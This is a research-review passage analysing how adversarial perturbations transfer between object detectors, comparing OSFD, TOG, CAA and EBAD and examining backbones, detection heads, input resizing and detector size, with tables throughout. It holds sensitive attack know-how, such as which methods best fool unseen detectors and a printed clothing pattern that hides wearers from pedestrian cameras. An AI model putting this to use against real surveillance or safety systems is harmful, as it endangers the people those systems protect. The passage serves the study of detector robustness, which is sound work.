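Ding and colleagues attacked 2,000 PASCAL VOC images with a budget of only 5/255. The table shows COCO's main score for perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. The TOG column uses the untargeted attack with momentum and random resizing added. The average covers seven target detectors.

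| Target | Clean (%) | TOG, improved (%) | OSFD, no transformations (%) | OSFD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 58.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| DETR | 62.3 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 52.1 | 17.3 | 30.2 | 4.9 |
| YOLOX | 71.7 | 33.6 | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| Average of seven | 62.2 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 3.9 |

The TOG column matters as much to this debate as the OSFD column. Chow and colleagues found that TOG, computed on Faster R-CNN, cut no other detector's accuracy by more than about 5%. In this test, it cuts YOLOX's accuracy by 53% and FCOS's by 96%, with a smaller perturbation budget. The two studies use different detectors, image sizes and step counts, so momentum and resizing may not explain all of the difference. Still, the results show that an attack on the full training loss can transfer well under the right conditions.

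OSFD without its transformations does worse on average than the improved TOG. Targeting features is therefore not enough, and transforming the image between steps seems to matter at least as much. Ding and colleagues also removed the transformations one at a time and found that rotation helped most. Without it, the average rose from 3.9% to 6.2%, compared with 4.8% without resizing and 4.6% without blur.

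Li, Chang and colleagues had found the opposite for TransRPN, which transferred worse with random resizing and left the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN with 11% instead of 2%. Their attack ran for at most 20 iterations, a tenth as many as OSFD, which may be too few for random changes to average out. With resizing, even the Faster R-CNN that shared the source's type of backbone kept 5% instead of 0%, so the attack had probably not converged.

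### Combining several source detectors

Another way to avoid overfitting is to attack several detectors at once, in the hope that a perturbation that fools all of them will also fool a new one. This is difficult because detectors use different losses with very different scales.

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, minimised a weighted sum of the losses of several source detectors. Their attack, CAA, tries to make a detector give one object a chosen wrong label, and it changes the other detections to fit. For example, to get a bird labelled as a table, CAA may also get a second bird labelled as a chair and make the detector report another chair that isn't there, because chairs often appear with tables. It bases these choices on statistics about which objects occur together, how far apart they usually are and how large they are.

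CAA adds these helper objects one at a time, up to six times, and tests the image on the target after each addition. It uses the target's output only to decide when to stop. This gives the attacker much less information than access to gradients would, but it still allows several attempts. Cai, Xie and colleagues report a success rate on average more than 10 percentage points higher than for attacks that ignore context.

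EBAD, from Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, deals with the problem of scale directly. They found that YOLOv3's loss for a chosen wrong label was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so a simple sum is almost entirely an attack on YOLOv3. EBAD gives source detector $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_j L_j}{N L_i},$$

where $L_i$ is its loss and $N$ the number of sources. With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each detector then contributes 30.5 to the total.

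In its second stage, EBAD adjusts these weights to suit a particular target. It computes a perturbation, measures the target's loss on it, raises or lowers one weight, and keeps the change that brings the target closest to the chosen wrong answer. This takes only 5 to 10 queries, but it requires the target's loss, which an attacker who sees only final boxes and labels doesn't have. Winter and colleagues therefore class EBAD as a grey-box attack, meaning the attacker has partial knowledge of the target.

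Cai, Tan and Asif tested EBAD's transfer and query stages separately to see how much each contributes to its success. They used five target detectors, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as sources and a perturbation budget of 10/255. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the chosen wrong label in roughly the right place. The table gives the average success rate over the five targets.

| Version | Average success (%) |
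|---|---|
| Simple sum of losses | 10 |
| Queries only | 24 |
| Balanced weights only | 28 |
| Balanced weights and five queries | 49 |
| CAA | 27 |

Balancing alone nearly triples the success rate without using the target. However, an attack computed only on Faster R-CNN reached 29% in the same paper. That figure comes from the experiment with queries, where extra attempts may have helped even though a single source has no weights to adjust. So balancing mostly repaired the harm done by adding YOLOv3 without balancing, and two sources without queries were no better than one. Five sources with five queries raised the average success rate to 68%.

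These success rates are for putting one wrong label on one object, which is much harder than ruining a detector's output in any way possible. When Cai, Tan and Asif used five sources and ten queries to make objects vanish, the mAP of ATSS, a one-stage detector, fell from 54% to zero. An older query-only method needed 1,837 queries to lower the mAP to 4%.

### The attacks on one benchmark

Each of these papers used its own images, targets and measure of success, but in 2026 Winter and colleagues tested OSFD, CAA and EBAD under the same conditions. They used MMDetection's COCO-trained detectors and images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, whose 20 classes also appear in COCO. Their main score is AP50, and the table gives its relative drop for detectors that were not among an attack's sources.

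| Attack | Source | FCOS | DETR | YOLOX | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD | Faster R-CNN | 96.7% | 93.4% | 70.2% | 70.4% |
| OSFD | YOLOv3 | 92.6% | 89.5% | 84.3% | source |
| CAA | both | 41.2% | 54.7% | 10.6% | source |
| EBAD, tuned on YOLOv3 | both | 39.0% | 53.9% | 12.1% | source |
| EBAD, tuned on Faster R-CNN | both | 36.0% | 47.4% | 10.9% | source |

OSFD's figures are close to white-box results. It cut the accuracy of its source model, Faster R-CNN, by 95.7% and that of FCOS by slightly more. FCOS and DETR have ResNet-50 backbones like the source, which may explain much of this. YOLOv3 and YOLOX have different backbones, but their accuracy still falls from 75.8% to about 22% and from 87.5% to about 26%, respectively. A DINO with a large transformer backbone loses only 15.4%.

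CAA and EBAD do far less damage, even though they use two sources and much larger pixel changes, partly because they try to change labels, while OSFD can succeed by causing any error. Winter and colleagues separated these effects with two further scores: AP with all classes merged, which ignores wrong labels, and the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. On DETR, EBAD tuned on YOLOv3 cut the first by 20.1% and the second by 34.3%, so it often left the box in place with a wrong label. OSFD from Faster R-CNN cut them by 95.9% and 68.8%.

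Winter and colleagues let EBAD query only Faster R-CNN or YOLOv3, which were already its sources, so its queries don't inflate these transfer figures. If anything, this restriction lowers them, because EBAD adjusted its weights to suit a detector it had already attacked with gradients, and could probably have done more damage to FCOS or YOLOX by querying them instead.

The mismatch between training and test images could also exaggerate the damage, because a COCO-trained detector might make less confident predictions on VOC photographs. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on clean VOC images and attacked it again. Its score under the weakest version of EBAD rose from 22.0% to 48.7%, so the mismatch had made label attacks look much stronger. But its score under OSFD attacks crafted on Faster R-CNN rose only from 22.4% to 23.3%. The mismatch therefore doesn't explain OSFD's success,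 at least on YOLOv3.

### Computing time and visible damage

OSFD took 44 seconds per image on Winter and colleagues' graphics card, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA. At that speed, OSFD would need about 61 hours to attack COCO's 5,000 validation images. This is a burden for researchers and rules out computing a new perturbation for each frame of live video, but it hardly matters to someone altering a few photographs before uploading them.

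The more serious question is whether OSFD transfers well simply because it damages the image more. Its largest pixel change is 7/255, the smallest of any attack in the benchmark, but the largest pixel change is a poor measure of how visible an attack is. Winter and colleagues also used LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance that compares the features a trained classifier computes for the original and attacked images. A score of 0 means no difference. They judged informally that changes are hard to see below 0.2 and leave visible marks above 0.3.

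| Attack | Average largest change (out of 255) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| OSFD, Faster R-CNN source | 7 | 0.17 |
| OSFD, YOLOv3 source | 7 | 0.20 |
| EBAD, $\epsilon$ = 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, $\epsilon$ = 30 | 30 | 0.40 |
| CAA, $\epsilon$ = 10 | 44 | 0.13 |
| CAA, $\epsilon$ = 30 | 56 | 0.31 |

OSFD is clearly more visible than you would expect from its limit of 7/255. The YOLOv3 version has a perceptual distance of 0.19 in the paper's main text, nearly twice that of EBAD at 10/255. But the transfer results above for CAA and EBAD come from their versions with $\epsilon$ = 30. By the same measure, those versions distort the image much more than OSFD and still transfer far less, so visible damage can't explain OSFD's lead over them.

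The measurements have two weaknesses. LPIPS compares features inside a neural network, and OSFD is designed to distort such features, so LPIPS may exaggerate how much of the change a person would notice. The other weakness is that OSFD works on a resized copy of the image, which Winter and colleagues returned to its original dimensions before computing LPIPS.

Resizing seems to have changed the images considerably. A typical VOC photograph of 500 by 375 pixels has 562,500 colour values. If none of them moved by more than 7, the Euclidean distance between the two images could be at most

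$$7 \times \sqrt{562{,}500} = 5{,}250.$$

Winter and colleagues report an average of 7,708 for OSFD from Faster R-CNN. Enlarging and shrinking a photograph must therefore have added changes of its own, and some of the 0.17 may come from resizing alone. Running clean photographs through the same resizing would show how much. It would also help to know whether the detectors received the resized copies or the restored ones, since AFOG failed at this point. OSFD's rotations and blurring probably make it more robust, but the benchmark doesn't test that separately.

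### Lei and colleagues' result in this light

Attacks made on a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN can do much more damage to other detectors than the 16% drop Lei and colleagues measured on their MobileNet detector. With less than half their pixel limit, OSFD used such a source to cut the accuracy of YOLOv3 and YOLOX by 70%. Both have different backbones and heads from the source, whereas the MobileNet Faster R-CNN keeps the source's head design. Random noise does far too little damage to explain a 70% drop.

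U-ScorePGD, their own attempt at better transfer, still raised the source detector's loss. Its small gain fits the view that attacks on a detector's output overfit to that detector, but the improved TOG shows that such attacks can transfer much better when they shift the image between steps.

It is unknown how OSFD would affect the MobileNet detector, because Winter and colleagues included no MobileNet target. YOLOv3 and YOLOX have large convolutional backbones, and a small network built for phones may rely on different features. A direct test would be to compute OSFD perturbations for the same 500 images on the same ResNet-50 detector, then run the MobileNet version on the perturbed images, with random noise of the same size for comparison. At 44 seconds per image, this would take about six hours.

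## Whether the backbone or the detection head decides the outcome

OSFD did more damage to FCOS and DETR, which have the same type of backbone as its Faster R-CNN source, than to YOLOv3 and YOLOX, which have different types. Some researchers conclude from results like these that a perturbation damages any detector whose backbone computes similar features. Others argue that heads and training objectives matter as much, and point to attacks that work on YOLO but fail on Faster R-CNN. If the backbone decides the outcome, an attacker's job is fairly easy, because many detectors start from one of a few public backbones.

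OSFD alone can't show whether the backbone or the head decides the outcome. It distorts the features of the source's backbone and never uses the source's head, so its damage should follow the backbone almost by design. PGD on the training loss is a fairer test because its gradient passes through the head as well.

### Three heads on two backbones

Li, Chen and Hu ran that test on COCO with six detectors, combining the heads of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR with each of two backbones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network with a similar number of parameters. They then attacked each detector and ran all six on the altered images. The table gives AP50 for two of the target detectors, grouped by what they shared with the source detector.

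| Target | Clean (%) | White-box (%) | Same backbone, other head (%) | Other backbone, same head (%) | Both different (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 | 36.3 (from FCOS) | 41.0 | 41.8 to 42.6 |
| DN-DETR, ResNet-50 | 49.1 | 27.7 | 33.9 to 34.0 | 35.3 | 35.8 to 35.9 |

They conclude that perturbations transfer more easily between heads than between backbones. For the Faster R-CNN in the table, an attack from FCOS with the same backbone does 83% of the white-box damage, and an attack from a Faster R-CNN with the other backbone does 63%. The order is the same for DN-DETR, but the gap is small. Using DN-DETR's backbone in the source model lowers the score by a further 1.9 points, and using DN-DETR's head lowers it by about half a point.

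Attacks crafted on detectors that share neither the backbone nor the head with the target still do 56% to 62% of the white-box damage. What all six detectors have in common therefore contributes more to the damage than a matching backbone or a matching head.

The models in Li, Chen and Hu's matrix were all adversarially trained. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained classifiers learn to rely on the same meaningful regions of an image, so an attack on those regions transfers between them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this transfer with PGD at 4/255. Attacks transferred between four hardened classifiers of different designs 5.8% of the time on average, even though white-box attacks on the same models succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Attacks from a standard ResNet-50 succeeded 100% of the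 time on the source and 2.8% of the time on three other standard classifiers. Li, Chen and Hu's matrix may therefore understate how much changing the backbone matters for standard detectors.

The ResNet-50 detectors also started from the same pre-trained weights, and training then changed the backbone at only a tenth of the usual rate. Their backbones therefore have nearly the same filters as well as the same design, and the matrix can't show which of these similarities causes the damage to transfer.

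The comparison of heads is complicated by the feature pyramid, which Faster R-CNN and FCOS both have, while the DN-DETR tested here works from a single feature map. With a ConvNeXt-T backbone, FCOS scores 34.0% under attacks from Faster R-CNN and 37.8% under attacks from DN-DETR. The Faster R-CNN attacks may do more damage because both heads read from a pyramid.

### A more robust backbone

Li, Chen and Hu found that replacing a ResNet-50 backbone with ConvNeXt-T raised AP50 under white-box attack from 25.5% to 32.4% for Faster R-CNN, from 25.2% to 31.7% for FCOS and from 27.7% to 32.0% for DN-DETR. Changing the head while keeping the same backbone changed AP50 by at most 2.5 points.

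Part of the gain comes from higher accuracy on clean images, where Faster R-CNN's AP50 rose from 49.3% with ResNet-50 to 55.4% with ConvNeXt-T. The detector also kept more of its clean score under attack, 58% with ConvNeXt-T compared with 52% with ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T was already more robust before it became part of a detector. As an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, it labeled 48.8% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50.

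They then moved computation from the heads to the backbone, adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and cutting Faster R-CNN's head from 17.7 million parameters to 7.3 million. Faster R-CNN's AP50 under attack rose slightly, to 33.3%, and FCOS and DN-DETR improved by similar amounts. They attribute this to a perturbation's effect growing from layer to layer, which makes it best to suppress it early.

This is good evidence that the backbone largely determines how well a *hardened* detector withstands a direct attack. It provides little evidence about which other detectors a perturbation will transfer to.

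### The same question on standard detectors

Chen and colleagues built a transfer matrix from standard models, using driving scenes and a budget of 16/255. They attacked six detectors and also segmentation models such as Mask R-CNN, which is Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that outlines each object. The table gives each detector's mAP, with the sources across the top, grouped by backbone. "F" stands for Faster R-CNN, "R" for RetinaNet and "M" for Mask R-CNN, and R50 and R101 are ResNets with 50 and 101 layers.

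| Target | Clean | F, R50 | R, R50 | M, R50 | F, R101 | R, R101 | F, Swin-T | R, PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, R50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 18.4 | 11.8 |
| F, R101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 18.5 | 13.0 |
| F, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 20.7 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 14.8 |
| R, R50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 17.0 | 10.2 |
| R, R101 | 29.2 | 7.7 | 2.63 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 17.9 | 11.9 |
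| R, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 13.0 | 8.9 | 18.4 | 0.04 |

Attacks transfer well between detectors with ResNet backbones, even when the backbones differ in depth. An attack made on the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN cuts the ResNet-50 version's accuracy from 30.2% to 5.7%. An attack made on the Swin-T version, which has the same head but a transformer backbone, cuts it only to 18.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the detection head.

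The four ResNet detectors allow a cleaner comparison because they combine two heads with two depths. The backbone's effect can be isolated by comparing attacks from two sources with the same head, only one of which matches the target's depth. The ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN scores 0.34% under attack from the ResNet-50 RetinaNet and 3.6% under attack from the ResNet-101 RetinaNet, so matching the depth lowers its score by 3.3 points. The average drop over the four targets is also 3.3 points. The same calculation for the head gives an average drop of 0.1 points. A matching head strengthens the attack on both RetinaNets but weakens it on both Faster R-CNNs.

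That odd pattern arises because RetinaNet is the better source. Attacks from the ResNet-50 RetinaNet do more damage than attacks from the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN on every detector except the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN. Mask R-CNN is a worse source than either, although its head is the most similar to Faster R-CNN's. Its attack takes the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 30.2% to 8.8%, a severe loss but much smaller than the one RetinaNet causes. So the source's head matters a great deal in these results, but it doesn't need to resemble the target's for the attack to transfer well.

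A shared backbone isn't always enough for an attack to transfer well either. Attacks made on Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a Swin-T backbone, lower the Swin-T Faster R-CNN's accuracy only to 22.4%, while attacks made on ResNet-50 detectors lower it to between 11.5% and 20.7%. But attacks made on Mask2Former are weak in general. They cut the accuracy of the other five detectors by only 17% to 20%, compared with 30% for the one detector that shares its backbone.

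### Attacks from DETR

The best evidence for the head from image-wide PGD comes from Nazeri and colleagues, who define a transfer rate as

$$TR = \frac{\text{points of mAP lost by the target}}{\text{points of mAP lost by the source}}.$$

On COCO, PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 DETR had a transfer rate of 106.2% on a ResNet-101 DETR, but only 54.8% on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. (The rate can exceed 100% if the target has more accuracy to lose.) The damage therefore transferred much better to a detector with the same head and a deeper backbone than to one with the same type of backbone and a different head. The reverse happened with Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

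The feature pyramid may explain this conflict. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN both use one, whereas DETR sends a single coarse feature map to its transformer, so replacing DETR's head with Faster R-CNN's changes much more of the network than replacing RetinaNet's does. The two ResNets also differ less than ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T do. Comparing a modest change of backbone with a drastic change of head isn't a fair test of which matters more.

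Transfer also seems to depend on how closely the attack is fitted to the source model. FGSM, which takes a single step, had nearly the same transfer rate to the deeper DETR (71.8%) as to Faster R-CNN (66.9%). Nazeri and colleagues suggest that FGSM relies less on gradients specific to DETR, and they rate it the best of their attacks at transferring to another type of network. PGD still did more damage in absolute terms. Its 54.8% transfer rate amounts to a loss of about 18 points of mAP, compared with about 8.5 for FGSM's 66.9%, because FGSM did much less damage to the source model.

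The result also varies with the data. When Nazeri and colleagues retrained all the detectors on KITTI, a driving dataset, PGD's transfer rate to Faster R-CNN rose to 77.6%, compared with 95.8% to the deeper DETR.

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* gives evidence that an attack can transfer even when neither the backbone nor the head matches. Images altered against YOLOv8x succeeded 80.44% of the time against a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, which has a different backbone and head. The rate against RetinaNet was 84.37%, compared with 16.23% for DAG on the same task. These success rates can't be compared with falls in mAP, but the difference between the two attacks is large.

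### Adversarial clothing

The sharpest failures of transfer come from patches. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a printed clothing pattern that hides the wearer from pedestrian detectors on high-mounted cameras. Unlike a PGD perturbation, a patch covers a limited area, can change the pixels there by any amount, and must work unchanged in every image. Huang and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern over many backgrounds, poses and camera angles, using a 3D model of a clothed person.

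Patterns made for one YOLO detector worked well on others. A YOLOv5 pattern, for instance, succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2. On Faster R-CNN, YOLO patterns succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time. The low end is no better than plain white patches, which succeeded about 5% of the time in another of the paper's tests. Patterns made for D-DETR, a later relative of DETR, succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO detectors, but YOLO patterns succeeded 16.19% to 61.90% of the time on D-DETR.

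Huang and colleagues attribute both the decline and the asymmetry to mismatched heads and training objectives. Their experiment can't support that because the backbones also differed. The YOLO detectors in the matrix use versions of Darknet, while Faster R-CNN and D-DETR use ResNet-50. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which studies a patch attack with a separate trigger, has the same problem. The attack's success rate was 46.9% to 50.0% between two YOLO versions and 26.1% to 30.9% from YOLO to EfficientDet, which has a different backbone and head.

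Similarity between D-DETR and YOLO is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain the asymmetry in transfer, whichever part of the detectors is compared. Some detectors must be better sources of attacks, or easier targets, for reasons other than similarity, as RetinaNet was in Chen and colleagues' matrix.

The size of the drop is also in doubt. Elsewhere in the paper, a YOLOv2 pattern succeeds against Faster R-CNN 76.62% to 79.24% of the time at overlap thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, far above any figure for that pair in the transfer matrix. The two tests presumably used different conditions, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. These results are weak evidence about image-wide perturbations, both because of this discrepancy and because the attack is so unlike PGD.

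### DINO and the two Swin backbones

DINO with a Swin-L backbone was the hardest target in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, so it is a good test of whether damage follows the backbone. If it does, attacks built on a source model with a related backbone should reduce DINO's accuracy more than attacks built on models with unrelated backbones. The benchmark included a Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, a much smaller backbone from the same family as Swin-L. The table gives the relative drop in AP50 under OSFD.

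| Target | From Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | From YOLOv3, Darknet | From Mask R-CNN, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | source | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 70.4% | source | 67.3% |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 70.2% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 77.6% | 85.5% | source |
| DINO, Swin-L | 15.4% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

As predicted, DINO loses 40.2% of its accuracy to attacks generated on the Swin-T detector, 2.6 times as much as to attacks generated on Faster R-CNN. The related backbone probably accounts for much of the difference, because the Swin-T detector isn't an unusually strong source overall. Attacks generated on YOLOv3 do more damage to both Faster R-CNN and YOLOX.

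DINO keeps about 60% of its accuracy, more than any other target in the table. Winter and colleagues describe a general gap between convolutional networks and transformers, but their own Swin-T results contradict that. Mask R-CNN with Swin-T loses 77.6% to attacks from a ResNet-50 source, more than the convolutional YOLOv3 and YOLOX do, so a transformer backbone alone doesn't protect a detector.

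A transformer head like DINO's isn't enough to protect a detector either. DETR has one on a ResNet-50 backbone, and it loses 93.4% of its accuracy to attacks from the same source model. DINO's protection may come from the combination of backbone and head, its size, the data its backbone learned from, or something else in its training. The benchmark changes all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects. White-box attacks still leave DINO with almost no accuracy.

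### Why perturbations transfer at all

A perturbation transfers if it pushes the target detector's outputs toward errors, regardless of which parts of the network are called the backbone and the head. Researchers have proposed several reasons why two networks might respond similarly to the same perturbation.

The most direct account is aligned gradients. Wang and colleagues measure alignment as the average cosine similarity between two models' gradients,

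$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{g_n \cdot h_n}{\|g_n\| \, \|h_n\|},$$

where $g_n$ and $h_n$ are the gradients of the two losses on image $n$. A value of 1 means that the same small change hurts both models most, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on hardened classifiers, adds the smoothness of the loss as another factor in this theory. On a smooth loss, a direction that works at one point keeps working nearby, so the perturbation is less of a fluke.

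Sharing a backbone architecture isn't enough to align two models' gradients, and attacks can barely transfer between them. Wang and colleagues ran PGD at 4/255 on two ResNet-50 classifiers, one standard and one adversarially trained. Attacks crafted on the standard model fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6% of the time.

One possible explanation for aligned gradients is that the detectors rely on the same non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network recognise objects but that people can't perceive. If a faint texture is correlated with buses in COCO, two detectors trained on COCO may both learn it, whatever their architecture, and an attack that erases it would fool both. If this explanation is right, attacks should transfer better between models trained on the same images.

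*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a geometric account. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and an attack can push one feature by way of another. Suppose a second network arranges its features in the same way except for a rotation $Q$. Rotations preserve the overlaps:

$$(Q v_i)^\top (Q v_k - Q v_j) = v_i^\top (v_k - v_j),$$

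where $v_i$ is the direction of an input feature and $v_j$ and $v_k$ are the directions of the right and wrong answers. The best attack on one network is then also the best attack on the other, even if no single neuron in them matches. In the paper's tests, 98% of attacks transferred when the data led the models to similar arrangements, 33% when the similarity was partial, and 5% when the features in the data were uncorrelated.

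Shared pre-training can give two detectors similarly arranged features. Detectors that start from the same ImageNet weights begin with identical features, and fine-tuning may not change them much. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on internal representations transferred strongly between language models fine-tuned from the same starting model, whose representations were still very similar. The training objective may also matter. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), a study of detectors for synthetic images, attacks transferred between Swin and CLIP backbones about 56% of the time but worked poorly on DINOv2, an image model unrelated to the detector DINO. The paper suggests that Swin and CLIP had more similar pre-training objectives.

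Input resolution is unrelated to learned features, but its effect can be mistaken for that of the detection head. If a YOLO runs at 416 pixels and a Faster R-CNN at 800, an attack may fail to transfer between them more because of resizing than because of anchors or proposals. Resizing undid most of AFOG's damage to DETR.

### An experiment that could separate them

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, ran the kind of experiment that object detection lacks. They trained 60 classifiers to judge whether a face is real, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training data. They then tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of models at a budget of 8/255. To isolate each factor, they compared pairs that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other factors fixed. The table gives the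 average gain in success rate from sharing each factor, in percentage points.

| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pre-training | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Type of backbone (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The backbone matters most under AutoAttack, while pre-training and training data both matter more under CW-EOT, an attack that averages its objective over random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. These transformations may remove details specific to one architecture and leave patterns that come from the data. If object detectors behave similarly, whether the backbone or the head matters more depends on the attack.

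An attacker may not need a source model that matches the target. Mamede and colleagues pooled perturbations from the two attacks and many sources, leaving out every source with the target's backbone or its full set of manipulated training images. On average, at least one perturbation fooled the target 64.48% of the time. This is an upper bound on a real attacker's success, since the attacker wouldn't know in advance which perturbation would work. The researchers also trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the results.

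A version for object detectors could test every combination of two backbones, two heads, two independently pre-trained sets of weights for each backbone, and two input sizes. Training each of the 16 combinations three times would give 48 detectors and 2,256 ordered pairs. The experiment would need PGD on the full loss, a feature attack such as OSFD, and random noise for comparison. It would also need several small perturbation budgets, because at 16/255 many of the scores in Chen and colleagues' matrix are already too close to zero to compare.

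The theories predict different results. If attacks transfer because detectors share weights, transfer between two ResNet-50 Faster R-CNNs should drop sharply when their backbones come from separate pre-training runs, but only slightly if the shared design is the cause. If transfers fail because of differences in resolution, they should improve once source and target resize images in the same way. Training some detectors on separate halves of COCO would test whether features learned from the same photographs contribute to transfer. Measuring gradient alignment for every pair would show whether it still predicts transfer among pairs that share the same parts.

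Testing the head's effect requires a different control, because training a detector with a new head also changes its backbone. Freezing one backbone and training several heads on it would keep the features identical. If an attack then damaged one detector but not another, the difference would have to come from the heads.

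## Whether a lighter detector is safer

Cameras, phones and drones often run lighter detectors because they have little computing power. Lei and colleagues' MobileNet detector kept most of its accuracy on images altered to attack a ResNet-50 detector. This may be only because the two detectors differ, rather than because small networks are harder to fool. If so, an attacker could remove the protection by altering the images against a detector more like the MobileNet one, or by using a better attack.

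### Seven detectors attacked with each other's perturbations

An experiment in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) helps to tell these explanations apart. They computed EBAD perturbations on each of seven detectors, using 500 COCO images and a budget of 10/255, then ran all seven on every set of altered images. The table gives the relative drop in what the paper calls mAP. This appears to be AP50, because the paper's Faster R-CNN scores 58.1% on clean images. The noise column comes from a separate test on all 5,000 validation images, with the same budget. GLIP is a detector that also learned from text.

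| Target | Own perturbations | Average from the other six | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 43.38% | 4.41% | 2.41% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 27.40% | 11.10% | 5.78% |
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 22.83% | 5.10% | 2.84% |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 18.27% | 6.62% | 4.41% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 17.44% | 9.96% | 5.85% |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.85% | 4.58% | 3.26% to 4.06% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 8.01% | 7.85% | 5.54% |

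The MobileNet version of YOLOv3 loses the most accuracy to perturbations computed from its own gradients and the least to those computed from other detectors' gradients. The images, perturbation budget and attack are the same in both cases, so only the source of the gradient differs. Small changes to an image can therefore easily reduce this model's accuracy, but other detectors' gradients are a poor guide to which changes will do so.

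The earlier calculation with gradient signs gives a rough idea of how poor. If accuracy fell in proportion to the rise in loss, which is only approximately true, the share $q$ of colour values where the signs agree would follow from

$$2q - 1 \approx \frac{4.41}{43.38} \approx 0.10,$$

so $q$ would be about 55%. The same calculation gives about 61% for the Darknet version.

That doesn't make the lighter model safer against outsiders. Its average loss of 4.41% is barely below the 5.10% of the Darknet version, which has a much larger backbone, and random noise could account for more than half of either figure. After subtracting the noise, FCOS, DETR and both versions of YOLOv3 lose between 2.0% and 2.3%, and GLIP loses less. The MobileNet detector's small loss therefore mostly reflects how little EBAD transfers from a single source.

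The 43.38% also calls for some caution because EBAD, which tries to change labels, is a weak white-box attack. In the same study, ten iterations of TOG cut the Darknet YOLOv3's score by 60%, while EBAD computed on that model cut it by 22%. A well-tuned PGD attack would probably bring all seven detectors' scores close to zero.

Nguyen and colleagues' finding that white-box and black-box robustness are uncorrelated depends heavily on one model. The correlation across their seven detectors is −0.23, but it becomes +0.30 without the MobileNet YOLOv3. Seven detectors are too few to show much more than that a detector can rank very differently on the two measures.

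The lighter YOLOv3, which uses MobileNet, is a slightly weaker source of attacks than the Darknet version. Its perturbations lower the Darknet version's accuracy by 6.22%, while the Darknet version's perturbations lower its accuracy by 7.58%. On the other five detectors, the average loss is 6.9% from the MobileNet version's perturbations and 8.0% from the Darknet version's. In Chow and colleagues' TOG results on PASCAL VOC, the MobileNet YOLOv3 also lost at least as much accuracy as the Darknet one to attacks from both SSDs and from Faster R-CNN.

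### One design at several sizes

MobileNet and Darknet differ in design as well as size, so comparing models from one family is better. Nguyen and colleagues tested four sizes of RTMDet, a family of fast one-stage detectors, on the full COCO validation set. They computed the EBAD perturbations on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD together, again at 10/255. The table shows relative drops in AP50 in the first two columns and in AP averaged over ten overlap thresholds in the last two.

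| RTMDet size | Noise | EBAD, all objects | EBAD, large objects | EBAD, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.80% | 12.26% | 12.86% | 16.67% |
| Medium | 4.05% | 11.39% | 10.22% | 22.47% |
| Large | 3.78% | 9.88% | 8.32% | 23.25% |
| Extra-large | 3.83% | 9.80% | 7.22% | 19.17% |

The tiny model loses the most overall, though only 2.5 points more than the extra-large one. When Nguyen and colleagues used only Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as source models, the medium model lost the most, so the ranking depends on the source models.

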